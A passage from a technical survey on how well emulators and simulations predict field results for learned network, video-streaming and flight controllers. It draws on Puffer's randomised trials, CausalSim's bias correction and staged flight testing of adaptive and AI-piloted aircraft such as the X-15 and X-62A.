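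When up to 5% of packets were lost at random, rather than because of congestion, the learned controllers were resistant, but the sending rates of Cubic and BBR fell sharply. Neither group was therefore more robust to every kind of change.

### Whether the studies conflict

Both studies tested Orca and Cubic on changing links, but they had no other controllers in common in these tests and never used the same conditions. Mazilu and colleagues measured average performance and Chen and colleagues measured the worst case, which may partly explain their opposite conclusions. However, their results also differ on average performance. Orca and Cubic were about equal on Chen and colleagues' random traces, using 95.6% and 94.5% of the link, but Orca fell far behind with Mazilu and colleagues' random changes.

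The change in link delay is the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues varied only the link's rate and kept its delay at 10 milliseconds, so a controller that relies on the shortest round-trip time observed so far had a correct reference. Mazilu and colleagues varied both rate and delay. The two experiments also differ in buffer size and in how often the link changes, so confirming the cause would require running Orca and Cubic on the same traces with and without changes in delay.

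The studies also differ in how far their test conditions were from the training conditions. The range of 1 to 96 Mbps in the adversarial tests matches the traces used to develop Canopy, whereas Mazilu and colleagues deliberately tested Sage and Astraea outside their training ranges. A controller that handles hard sequences within its training range can still fail at a round-trip time it wasn't trained on.

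The adversarial study did not measure fairness, so fairness is not part of the disagreement. The study also used a single buffer setting, so it could not have shown the reversals that Mazilu and colleagues saw between small and large buffers. Its two learned controllers are closely related, so the finding that they lose less utilisation than hand-designed controllers applies to one family of controllers, on a path with a constant short delay and no competing flows.

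Chen and colleagues expect changes in link delay to matter less than changes in bandwidth, but they did not test this. Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite for hand-designed controllers. Using a search that could vary the link's rate from 1 to 100 Mbps, its delay from 5 to 100 milliseconds, and the size of its buffer, they found conditions in which Cubic left 46% of the available bandwidth unused and BBR left 79%. When they described the link only by its delivery times, as an earlier tool had done, the worst results were 30% for Cubic and 14% for BBR. Part of this gap arises because delivery times give the search more numbers to adjust, but Ahmed and colleagues describe changes in delay as critical.

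Some of the poor results came from software faults rather than the control algorithms. The search exposed a rare bug in the Linux kernel that makes a sender stop transmitting until a timer expires, and a second problem that can cut a sender's rate abruptly and permanently. A simulation of the algorithms alone would have missed both. The most direct test of the learned controllers would be a search in which an adversary varies the delay of a path that several flows share, but neither group has run one yet.

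## Field trials that check emulator results

A trial on the real network can show whether an emulator ranked a set of controllers correctly. The most informative trial for learned network controllers took place on Puffer, a public website run by Stanford University researchers that streams live television. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) compared five controllers there with real viewers. Yan had also led the work on Pantheon's calibrated emulators. The trial figures below come from the September 2019 version, which covers 458,801 streams and 8.5 years of video. The published version has more data.

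### Choosing the next piece of video

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks and compresses each chunk in several versions. On Puffer, a chunk lasts about two seconds and has ten versions, from about 200 kilobits per second to about 5,500. The controller chooses which version of the next chunk to send. The viewer's player stores up to 15 seconds of video in a buffer and plays it at a steady rate. If the buffer empties, the video stalls, meaning the picture freezes until more video arrives.

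If the buffer holds b seconds of video before a download, it holds

max(0, b − s/c) + T

seconds afterwards. Here s is the size of the chunk in megabits, c is the throughput in Mbps, and T is the chunk's playing time. Suppose the buffer holds six seconds and the controller sends two-second chunks at 4 Mbps over a path that delivers 2 Mbps. Each chunk takes four seconds to arrive and adds only two seconds of video, so the third one freezes the picture for two seconds. A more cautious controller would avoid the stall by sending a blurrier picture.

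| Controller | How it chooses | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| BBA | From the amount of video in the buffer | Nothing |
| MPC-HM | Predicts throughput from the last five chunks and plans the next five | Nothing |
| RobustMPC-HM | Like MPC-HM, but more cautiously | Nothing |
| Pensieve | A neural network chooses directly | The whole policy, by reinforcement learning in simulation |
| Fugu | Plans like MPC-HM, but a neural network predicts how long each chunk will take | The predictor, from Puffer's own recordings |

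Fugu's network outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of transmission time instead of a single best guess. Its inputs include the size of the proposed chunk and the state of the network connection. The researchers retrained it every day on the previous 14 days of data.

### The result on real viewers

Puffer assigned each session to a controller at random and did not reveal the assignment to viewers. The main trial ran for about seven months in 2019 and reached 44,907 network addresses. Yan and colleagues measured picture quality by SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original, and expressed it in decibels, with higher values being better.

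| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.12% | 16.9 dB | 0.68 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.25% | 16.8 dB | 0.72 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.8 dB | 1.03 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 dB | 0.97 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.10% | 16.2 dB | 0.90 dB |

BBA, the simplest of the five, did surprisingly well. It stalled less than MPC-HM at about the same picture quality, and its picture quality was better than Pensieve's, with no statistically detectable difference in stalls. Only Fugu beat BBA on both measures.

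Averages over all viewers partly hide how the controllers handle difficult conditions. Paths with an average throughput below 6 Mbps accounted for 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalls. On these paths Pensieve did reduce stalls, but its picture quality was considerably lower.

Fugu had some advantages over Pensieve. Its predictor learned from data collected on the site that hosted the trial, and its planner received the picture quality of every available version of the video, which Pensieve's network could not use. The trial therefore compares complete systems and does not show that a learned predictor is always better than a learned policy.

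### The same controllers in an emulator

Yan and colleagues then built a test environment similar to the one Pensieve's developers had used. They connected Puffer's server to real web browsers over links emulated with Mahimahi. Each link had a constant delay of 40 milliseconds and a capacity that followed Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recordings of US home broadband. The browsers played a ten-minute clip repeatedly over more than 15 hours of these recordings.

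In the emulator, nearly all the controllers lay along a trade-off between stalls and picture quality. Pensieve stalled the least, MPC-HM had the best picture, and the others came in between. This pattern did not hold in the field, where Fugu and RobustMPC-HM both stalled less than Pensieve, and MPC-HM stalled the most with a picture no better than BBA's. The emulator results gave no reason to expect Fugu to do better than the others on both measures.

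The researchers also trained a second version of Fugu on data from the emulator. From January to April 2019 they ran it on the live site alongside the other controllers, in an experiment with 45,695 streams and 328 days of video. The emulator-trained version did far worse than ordinary Fugu and every other controller. Both versions used the same planner, kind of network and objective, so the training data explain the difference. The choice of FCC recordings or the emulator's simplified network path could be at fault, but the experiment does not separate the two.

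### Explanations for the mismatch

Yan and colleagues suspect that the emulated links lacked the variability and rare extremes of real paths. This would hurt reinforcement learning most, because a policy such as Pensieve usually needs a simulator that responds to its decisions, while Fugu's predictor can learn from recordings of past transfers.

The Puffer researchers give two further reasons for Pensieve's weak result. Its developers had trained and tested it mostly on a single video, but the Puffer trial used a less-tested version that handles many videos. Pensieve also maximises bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, which is only a rough guide to picture quality. It had the second-highest bitrate in the trial but the second-lowest quality. The bitrate objective cannot fully explain failures in the field, however, because the emulator-trained version of Fugu optimised picture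 quality and still failed.

A later experiment weakens the explanation that the recordings were unrepresentative. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that one algorithm performed similarly on the site after it was retrained on throughput recorded on Puffer itself. The researchers argue that imitating the Internet requires more than replaying representative recordings, but they do not identify which missing effect matters most. They also could not explain why viewers with Fugu stayed 10% to 20% longer on average in the 2019 data, a difference that came entirely from sessions longer than two and a half hours.

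### How much video a field trial needs

Only 15,788 of the 458,801 streams, about 3%, had any stalls, and a few very long sessions contributed much of the viewing time. Even with about 1.75 years of video per controller, the 95% confidence interval for the stall rate extended 10% to 17% on either side of the mean. Earlier studies had claimed improvements of 3% to 25% from recorded traces or real-world experiments lasting hours or days.

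The width of such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Scaling the 2019 result this way gives a guide to what smaller and larger trials can detect:

| Video per controller | Approximate 95% interval for the stall rate |
|---|---|
| 5 days | ±110–190% |
| 39 days | ±40–70% |
| 120 days | ±23–39% |
| 1.75 years (measured) | ±10–17% |
| 11 years | ±4–7% |

Severe faults still show up quickly. When Yan and colleagues replaced the probabilities in Fugu's predictor with a single best guess, they needed only 39 days of video to show that viewers spent three to nine times as much time stalled. They calculate that distinguishing two controllers whose performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video. They consider reinforcement learning on live viewers impractical at Puffer's size because the algorithm would have to detect the effect of much smaller changes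 to its decisions.

An emulator avoids most of this randomness by giving every controller the same link conditions, but running it for longer does not reduce the error from choosing the wrong links.

Large companies can collect field data much faster. Yan and colleagues believe that YouTube serves over 50 million streams at any moment, enough to collect 8.5 years of video in about five seconds. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a week-long trial of a learned controller on more than 30 million viewing sessions at Facebook. Watch time rose by 0.2%, and the paper describes its gains as modest compared with those in academic studies. *PIRA* (2025) reports a more recent trial in which a short-video platform randomly divided 450,000 users between its existing system and a new one that chooses delivery networks and download sizes. After two weeks, the new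 system had reduced stalls and start-up delays, with average bitrate within 0.4% of the old system's.

Much smaller tests remain common. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) evaluates a decision tree derived from Pensieve on a real wireless network, with three five-minute sessions per algorithm. Fifteen minutes per algorithm is enough to check that the software runs, but far too little to compare stall rates.

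### Controllers with months-old training

A trained predictor may get worse as the network changes. In August 2019, Yan and colleagues tested this by running versions of Fugu trained in February, March, April and May alongside the version they retrained daily. They found no significant difference among the versions, even though the oldest was six months old.

Each version had only 106 to 131 days of video, so the trial could have missed a difference of 20% or more. In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) looked at almost 900 days of Puffer data. Compared with the February 2019 model, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalls by 4.17% on average. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much.

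Dietmüller and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the choice of training data. Random samples contain few difficult sessions. Their program, Memento, keeps samples that are unlike the others and retrains only when enough new kinds appear. In a 292-day deployment, it retrained seven times and reduced stalls by 14% compared with the February 2019 model, with almost no loss of picture quality. Each version streamed about 10.8 years of video, so this difference is probably not due to chance.

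Given these results, rapid decay is unlikely on Puffer, at least for Fugu's design. The results provide little evidence about sudden changes, and Yan and colleagues warn that Fugu could still fail for a user on an unfamiliar kind of network.

### Why replaying a recording is biased

Simulators of video streaming usually replay the throughput from recorded sessions. This assumes that a new controller would have received the same throughput as the old one. But a connection needs time to reach full speed, and small chunks often finish downloading before it does. The recorded throughput therefore depends partly on the chunk sizes the old controller chose.

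Suppose a path has a capacity of 4 Mbps. Small chunks achieve half of that capacity, and large chunks achieve 80%. The old controller always sent small chunks, so the recorded throughput is 2 Mbps. A tester wants to simulate a new controller that sends two-second chunks of 6 megabits each.

| | Throughput | Download time | Change in buffer per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 2 Mbps | 3 s | −1 s |
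| Real path | 3.2 Mbps | 1.9 s | +0.1 s |

When a recording of small chunks is used to test a controller that sends large ones, the simulator predicts that the buffer will drain and the picture will freeze, although the controller would work on the real path. A recording of large chunks would make a controller that sends small ones look better than it is. The bias is weaker in Mahimahi's traces of saturated links than in recordings of ordinary viewing, which do not show the path's capacity.

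A randomised trial lets the tester correct the recorded throughput without knowing the path's capacity. Suppose the trial assigns half the sessions to the old controller and half to the new one, and the average throughputs are 2.5 and 4 Mbps. Random assignment gives both groups the same average capacity, apart from chance, so the ratio of 1.6 must come from the size of the chunks. Multiplying the recorded 2 Mbps by 1.6 gives 3.2 Mbps, the correct throughput for large chunks on that path.

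### How CausalSim removes the bias

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, extend this idea to controllers that choose among many sizes and react to what they measure. Their simulator, CausalSim, trains three neural networks together:

- The first estimates the hidden state of the path from the chosen chunk and the throughput it achieved.
- The second tries to guess from this estimate which controller handled the session.
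- The third predicts the next buffer level and download time from the estimate, the current buffer level and the chosen chunk.

Because the trial assigned controllers at random, the true state of the path contains no information about which controller was in use. If the second network can predict the controller from the first network's estimate of that state, the estimate still depends on the controller's choices. Training therefore adjusts the first network until the second network's predictions are no better than chance, while keeping the third network's predictions accurate. To simulate a new controller, the program estimates the path's state at each step of a recording and predicts what would have happened with the new controller's choices.

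Alomar and colleagues used more than ten months of Puffer data from 2020 and 2021, covering five controllers and over 230,000 sessions on slow paths. They predicted the results of three hand-designed controllers, BBA and two versions of BOLA, each time using only sessions recorded with the other controllers.

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Ordinary replay | 49–68% |
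| Neural network without the correction | 29–187% |

The researchers also compared the predicted distribution of buffer levels with the real one. On average, CausalSim's error was 53% smaller than that of ordinary replay and 61% smaller than that of the uncorrected neural network. Its advantage was greatest when the old and new controllers made very different choices. In about 30% of cases, mostly those where the choices were similar, the uncorrected network was slightly better. CausalSim also ranked the two versions of BOLA in the wrong order, although they differed little in the field.

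A deployment then tested a case where the simulators gave opposite predictions. One version of BOLA had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer. Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to try over 150 settings of the two controllers in two days, and chose a new setting for BOLA. Ordinary replay predicted that the new version would stall 34% more than BBA. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version, and with real viewers BBA stalled 43% more. This is strong evidence that the correction can matter for a practical decision, but Puffer could accommodate only one such test. There was also too little data to show a difference in picture quality.

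CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial of controllers that behave differently enough from each other. It also assumes that the controller does not affect the hidden state of the path. This is reasonable when a controller chooses video chunks, but not when it chooses the data's route. A congestion controller that causes competing senders to slow down could also violate the assumption.

### A ranking that changed with the network

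Training in simulation does not always produce a poor controller. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, trained two policies by reinforcement learning on replayed Puffer sessions. They drew the recordings at random for one policy, called Unagi on the site. For the other, Maguro, they drew unusual recordings more often, because fewer than 6.5% of sessions had an average throughput too low for the highest picture quality.

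Both policies then ran on Puffer for a year, in a comparison covering 58.9 years of video. Maguro stalled 75% less than the BOLA version tuned with CausalSim, 78% less than the February 2019 version of Fugu and 81% less than BBA. It also had a better picture than all three. Patel and colleagues had trained it on ordinary replay, without CausalSim's correction, so training on biased replay can still produce a good controller. They changed the inputs, network and objective as well as the training data, so the comparison does not show exactly why Maguro succeeded where earlier policies had not. Even Unagi, which was trained on a random selection, stalled 45% less than the BOLA version.

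The success of Maguro and Unagi on Puffer did not carry over to other networks. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (*Into the Wild*, 2025) ran both controllers, the February 2019 version of Fugu, and BBA on servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. They recruited 11,156 viewers in 93 countries through a paid crowdsourcing service. On Puffer, Maguro and Unagi still stalled less than Fugu in March 2025. On the new servers, their stall rates were 277% and 265% higher than Fugu's, and BBA did about as well as Fugu. In São Paulo, Maguro and Unagi each stalled more than 3% of the time.

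Hoffman and colleagues collected only 510 hours of video, or about five days per controller. By the scaling above, a single stall rate would be very uncertain, although stalls were easier to measure than on Puffer because they were more common. The average viewer also watched for less than three minutes, so the start of the stream affected the results more than it does in long sessions. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the reversal is a strong reason not to assume that Puffer's ranking holds elsewhere.

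Puffer's audience may have changed too. The February 2019 version of Fugu, which was never retrained, stalled about half as much in February 2025 as when it was new. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that viewers with poor connections stopped returning, and faster networks could also explain some of the improvement. Either way, later trials on Puffer contain fewer difficult paths than the first.

### When to trust an emulator's ranking

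Before relying on an emulator's ranking, testers can check it against known field results, as Pantheon's developers did. The emulator with FCC recordings would have failed this check. Even a successful check gives little support for ranking a new controller that makes very different choices, since the errors of ordinary replay grew with that difference in CausalSim's tests. A lead smaller than the emulator's error, which averaged 17% for Pantheon, is also weak evidence that one controller is better than another. The field results used for the check should come from the networks where the new controller will run.

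Finding faults requires less realism. If a controller fails in an emulator under conditions that real paths can produce, developers can reproduce and fix the fault without knowing how often those conditions occur. *ReForge* (2026) uses an emulated link to check bitrate rules revised by a language model. After simulator tests, the rules control a real video player that downloads real files and keeps its own buffer. Using a real player can expose mistakes in the simulator's model of it. The link adds no delay or packet loss, so the test cannot measure their effect on the rules' performance.

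An emulator can also miss severe faults, so a short field trial with few viewers is a sensible next step. About a month of video is enough to detect a controller whose video stalls several times as much as its predecessor's. Ranking two controllers that both work well takes years of video, and the result applies to the viewers and networks in the trial.

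## Trials on aircraft, robots and other physical systems

A bad flight controller can destroy an aircraft, so engineers test controllers of physical systems in stages, each with more real parts or fewer restrictions than the last. They usually begin with hardware-in-the-loop tests. Next they run the real plant in a small, safe region of the operating domain, with a fallback controller or a human ready to take over. If the results match the predictions, they enlarge the region step by step, which aviation engineers call envelope expansion.

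| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal that a simulation misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer, sometimes the actuators | Late calculations, faulty connections, actuators slower than their model |
| Restricted trial with a fallback | The whole plant, in mild conditions | Errors in the plant model, real sensor noise, effects of switching the controller on and off |
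| Envelope expansion | The whole plant, up to its intended limits | Faults that appear only at high speed, in large movements or near other vehicles |

Testers can also run real hardware on simulated sensor data. *Learning Quadrotor Control From Visual Features Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) used a real drone with computed camera observations. The paper calls this a hardware-in-the-loop test, a term also used when the vehicle is simulated. The computed camera matched the one used in training, but noise from the motion-capture system still gave the policy inputs unlike those it had trained on. In successive trials, a person threw the drone into the air and it stabilised itself, though it settled more slowly and oscillated more than with a policy that received its state directly.

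### When a fallback has to take over

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over while it can still recover the plant. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate this moment by running a model of the aircraft forward under a backup manoeuvre. Let h be the margin to a limit, such as the height above a permitted floor. The program computes

h_I = min(lowest h during the next T seconds, h_b after T seconds)

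where h_b is at least zero if the aircraft has reached a condition, such as level flight, in which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. As long as h_I is not negative, the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits, provided the model is right.

Suppose the one-kilogram drone must stay above one metre, and its backup controller applies 14.81 newtons of thrust, which accelerates it upwards at 5 m/s². If the backup takes over at a height of two metres while the drone is descending at 3 m/s, the drone needs 3²/(2 × 5) = 0.9 metres to stop, so it stays 10 centimetres above the limit. If the motors deliver only 90% of the commanded thrust, it needs 1.28 metres and breaks the limit. It also breaks the limit if the backup takes over 0.05 seconds late. Engineers therefore need to test the backup as carefully as the controller it protects.

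Many safeguards switch abruptly to a backup controller. Singletary and colleagues instead blend the backup's commands with the pilot's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears the edge of the region from which it can recover. They tested this on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the system enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

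A human gave the commands in all these flights, so the flights tested the safeguard, not a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related safeguard with a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Such safeguards also enforce only the limits that someone has specified.

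### An adaptive controller that met its delay requirement

Adaptive controllers are the older type most similar to learned controllers because they adjust themselves during use. One kind, called L1, continually estimates the difference between an aircraft's actual and desired response and adds a command to cancel it. Filters remove the fastest-changing parts of that command.

In September 2009, NASA tested an L1 controller on the Generic Transport Model, a remote-controlled model airliner at 5.5% of full size. NASA required a delay margin (the extra delay a control loop tolerates) of 60 milliseconds, which the controller met in the design calculations. But in flight, the elevator command began to oscillate at 1.4 to 2 hertz after the controller took over.

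Seiler, Dorobantu and Balas, in *Robustness Analysis of an L1 Adaptive Controller*, found that the designers had used an inaccurate model of the elevator's actuator, with a bandwidth of 10 hertz and no delay. The updated model had a bandwidth of 5 hertz and a delay of 10 milliseconds, which adds about 16 degrees of phase lag at 1.8 hertz compared with the old one. The control computer was also on the ground, so measurements took about 6 milliseconds to reach it and commands took about 15 to reach the aircraft.

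Although the controller was adaptive, all its parts behaved almost linearly in most flight conditions, so Seiler and colleagues could calculate ordinary stability margins. The table gives the margins calculated with the updated models for the version that oscillated and its replacement. The disk margins are Seiler and colleagues' values converted to the α used earlier, with zero skew.

| | September 2009 | March 2010 |
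|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | 7.7 dB | 24.6 dB |
| Phase margin | 46 degrees | 57 degrees |
| Delay margin | 0.096 s | 2.3 s |
| Disk margin | 0.57 | 1.04 |
| Smallest distance between L(jω) and −1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Seiler and colleagues conclude that the margin requirement was insufficient because the models were inaccurate, but their figures suggest that better models alone would not have been enough. Even with the updated models, the first version has more than the required 60 milliseconds of margin and passes the usual 6 dB and 45 degree rule. Only the measures that let gain and phase change together show the weakness. The first version's disk margin is well below the 0.83 that would guarantee 6 dB and 45 degrees.

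A gain 57% too high and an extra delay of 31.5 milliseconds are together enough to destabilise the first version, although NASA required it to tolerate about twice that delay. Gain errors were a real possibility because airflow around the angle-of-attack sensor distorted its readings during flight tests. In a detailed nonlinear simulation, this combination made the aircraft oscillate at about 1.75 hertz, as it had in flight.

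Turbulence or sensor noise could also have driven the oscillation in a stable loop, so the match in frequency does not prove that the real loop was unstable. A stable loop whose frequency response comes within 0.46 of −1 roughly doubles the effect of disturbances at that frequency. The analysis did not model turbulence. In either case, the loop had too little stability margin.

The designers based the replacement on the better actuator and delay models, added pitch damping and made the controller react more slowly. The new controller flew without the oscillation in March 2010 and performed well again in June. NASA also used the scale model to test other adaptive designs. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, reports flights of a robust linear controller with and without an adaptive addition. Comparing the two helps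 testers separate the effect of adaptation from that of the underlying controller.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The best gain depended strongly on speed and altitude, so the MH-96 adjusted it during flight. It lowered the gain when a measure of control activity rose above a set level.

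*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Barshi and Statler, 2015) describes how the X-15-3 went out of control on 15 November 1967 at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from a spin, but the controller did not bring the aircraft out of its dive, according to *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007). The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

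The adaptive controller contributed to the X-15 accident, but NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the first fault to an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment, which spread into the guidance and control systems. Orr, Statler and Barshi studied the accident using reconstructed flight data and simulations of the controller. They describe failures in power, flight control and instruments that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions, and they also blame oversights in the design of the cockpit interface.

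Dydek's simulations show how the MH-96's gain adjustment could fail. In one, a control surface lost most of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft followed its planned path fairly well until about 200 seconds, then departed from it sharply. Persistent oscillations in the control signal kept the MH-96 from setting the gain correctly. A modern adaptive controller kept the simulated aircraft on course despite a severe failure.

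Dydek's conclusion that a modern controller would have made all 200 flights safe, "without a single exception", is stronger than the simulations support. They model a control surface losing effectiveness, which differs from the sequence NASA describes, in which an electrical fault also misled the pilot. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a later paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports reproducing the circumstances of the anomalous behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96. Even a good reproduction of one accident cannot establish how a new controller would have performed on every flight.

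The MH-96 had worked on earlier flights, but these were not a systematic search for its weaknesses. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, report that NASA mostly used its adaptive systems for unrelated research. A test that varied only the aircraft's aerodynamics would also have missed the accident's combination of a power fault, a disturbed controller and misleading instruments.

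### Neural and adaptive control on NASA's fighters

NASA later flew controllers with neural networks that learned during flight. On the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, the controller used dynamic inversion, a conventional method that calculates the commands for a desired response from a model of the aircraft. A neural network adjusted those commands to compensate for errors in the model. In flights from 2006 to 2008, engineers used the flight control system to simulate failures. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers tests in which they made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

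Imitating a failure tests the controller on a changed plant without real damage. But it covers only the failures that engineers choose, and the programme raised doubts about how the controller would handle others. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists intricate designs and unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the programme's problems. In 2009, NASA began a new project to develop simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could validate more thoroughly.

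The project used an F/A-18 fighter, and engineers first tested a controller without an adaptive part. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes its hardware-in-the-loop tests and flights. The flight results agreed well with the simulation, and the aircraft generally handled well, but with some notable deficiencies.

NASA then added three adaptive designs of increasing complexity and flew them under simulated failures or damage. The simplest adjusted one parameter for pitch and one for roll. The second used a more complex rule to update these parameters, and the third added another parameter to each axis. Engineers had generally seen better performance from more complex designs, but complexity also makes a controller harder to verify. Adding one element at a time lets them judge whether each improvement justifies the extra verification work.

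Engineers later used the same F/A-18 to test an adaptive controller for NASA's Space Launch System, because they could not fly the rocket repeatedly for experiments. They used flight data to identify a natural vibration of the fighter's airframe, then amplified it until the control loop became unstable. The rocket's adaptive controller suppressed the vibration in flight. Deliberately causing the instability gave much stronger evidence than an uneventful flight would have, although an F/A-18 does not bend exactly like a rocket.

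### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Testers can fly learned controllers on the X-62A, a full-size aircraft with much of the protection described above. From 1 to 16 December 2022, a US defence team flew 12 tests in which AI agents piloted it, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Some agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the programme's order of testing as simulation with the flight software, then hardware-in-the-loop simulation and further modelling, then live flight.

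Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, describes agents that practised in millions of simulated dogfights before flying. During the flights, the teams varied the starting conditions and simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's programme manager, quoted in The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023), reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He considered such differences normal and an important reason for flight tests.

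An F-16 does not return to steady flight on its own after a disturbance. A conventional flight control system constantly corrects it, so the agents did not have to. They operated the stick, rudder and throttle, and the conventional system turned the stick and rudder inputs into movements of the control surfaces. This arrangement leaves the fast inner loop to a controller that engineers know well, but the flights therefore provide little evidence about networks that move the control surfaces directly.

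In 2023, the team moved on to simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft first practised defensive manoeuvres, then flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently, but never had to during the dogfights. According to The Air Current, the AI had control under tightly constrained conditions.

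The campaign involved 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. If one unchanged agent had completed 21 independent flights without a failure, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights. Because the software changed during the campaign, the results do not support even that limit for the final version. They do show that staged testing can keep early flights safe while developers are still finding and fixing problems.

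The agents' task in the first campaigns was also easier than combat. According to Search, the opponent's aircraft transmitted its own position and motion to the agent, so the agent did not have to find it with noisy sensors. In April 2026, the X-62A flew with an infrared sensor that supplied live data to an agent. The aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. The intercepts show that the connection from sensor to controller worked, but the count is not a success rate.

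Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that month that tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Earlier in 2026, Lockheed Martin tested a missile-evasion agent in its own simulation software, in a detailed F-16 simulator and then on the X-62A, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Most of these public accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests or built the agents, and they contain few measurements that outsiders could use to compare simulation with flight.

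### Two surprises in a small interceptor

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports on simulated and real flights in which a learned controller steers a small aircraft towards a target. During training, the researchers varied the simulation by up to 30% to prepare the controller for errors in the flight model.

The policy also received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In simulation, this time stayed within a fixed range. In the real tests, the controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its authority over the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded every value from training, and the policy's behaviour became unpredictable.

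This fault came from the test procedure, so varying the aircraft's physical properties would not have revealed it. A hardware-in-the-loop test could have found it safely on the ground if the operator had used the same switching procedure for long enough. Restricted trials with a fallback need particular care with such procedures, because the fallback changes how and when the learned controller runs.

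The aircraft also unexpectedly kept swinging its nose from side to side, even in level flight. It did this in simulation too, so the reality gap was not the cause. The researchers first suspected that the policy was moving the camera to estimate the target's distance better. Replacing the simulated noisy camera with a perfect one almost eliminated the position error but did not change the oscillation. They then considered whether the policy was using the sideways motion as an air brake. A controller can therefore behave similarly in simulation and flight without engineers understanding or wanting that behaviour.

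### Field recordings and tests before release

The walking robot ANYmal, which the section on failure search described under adversarial attack, is also a commercial product. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, adapted a test program from drones to this robot and evaluated it for six months at its manufacturer, ANYbotics. The program, called Surrealist, works in two steps:

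1. It uses recorded paths and sensor readings to reproduce a real run in simulation.
2. It changes the reproduced scenario to find harder versions that cause unsafe behaviour.

Surrealist first makes the simulation match at least one real run, then searches for new conditions to test. It found weaknesses in ANYbotics' robot software that manual tests had missed, and the company made these simulations a required check before each release. A later version cut the time for a set of tests from hours to minutes, so developers could also compare new machine-learning models early. A simulation that matches one recorded run may not be realistic under very different conditions, so ANYbotics still needs physical trials.

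MazraehKhatiri also built a monitor for drones in operation. It learns what the control signals look like in normal flight and raises an alarm when they become unusual. At best, it detected uncertain behaviour with 96% precision and warned of an unsafe state up to 50 seconds in advance. Such a monitor could trigger a fallback controller, but it should not be the only trigger, because unusual navigation preceded at most 89% of unsafe states in the study. Developers can feed the scenarios that cause alarms back into Surrealist and test whether a new software version handles them.

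### How well simulated scores predict hardware results

If testers run several controllers both in simulation and on hardware, they can calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means that the real results increase exactly linearly with the simulated ones, and a correlation near 0 means that the two have little or no linear relation.

The double-pendulum results that Wiebe and colleagues published in 2025 cover too few controllers to show whether robustness scores in simulation predict success on hardware. Across the four finalists described earlier, the correlation between the simulation score and the number of successful hardware attempts works out at about −0.7. Leaving out MC-PILCO, which its team retrained on real data before the hardware round, changes it to about +0.3. The two real J-turns reported in 2026 are too few, and too similar in their conditions,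 for a useful correlation.

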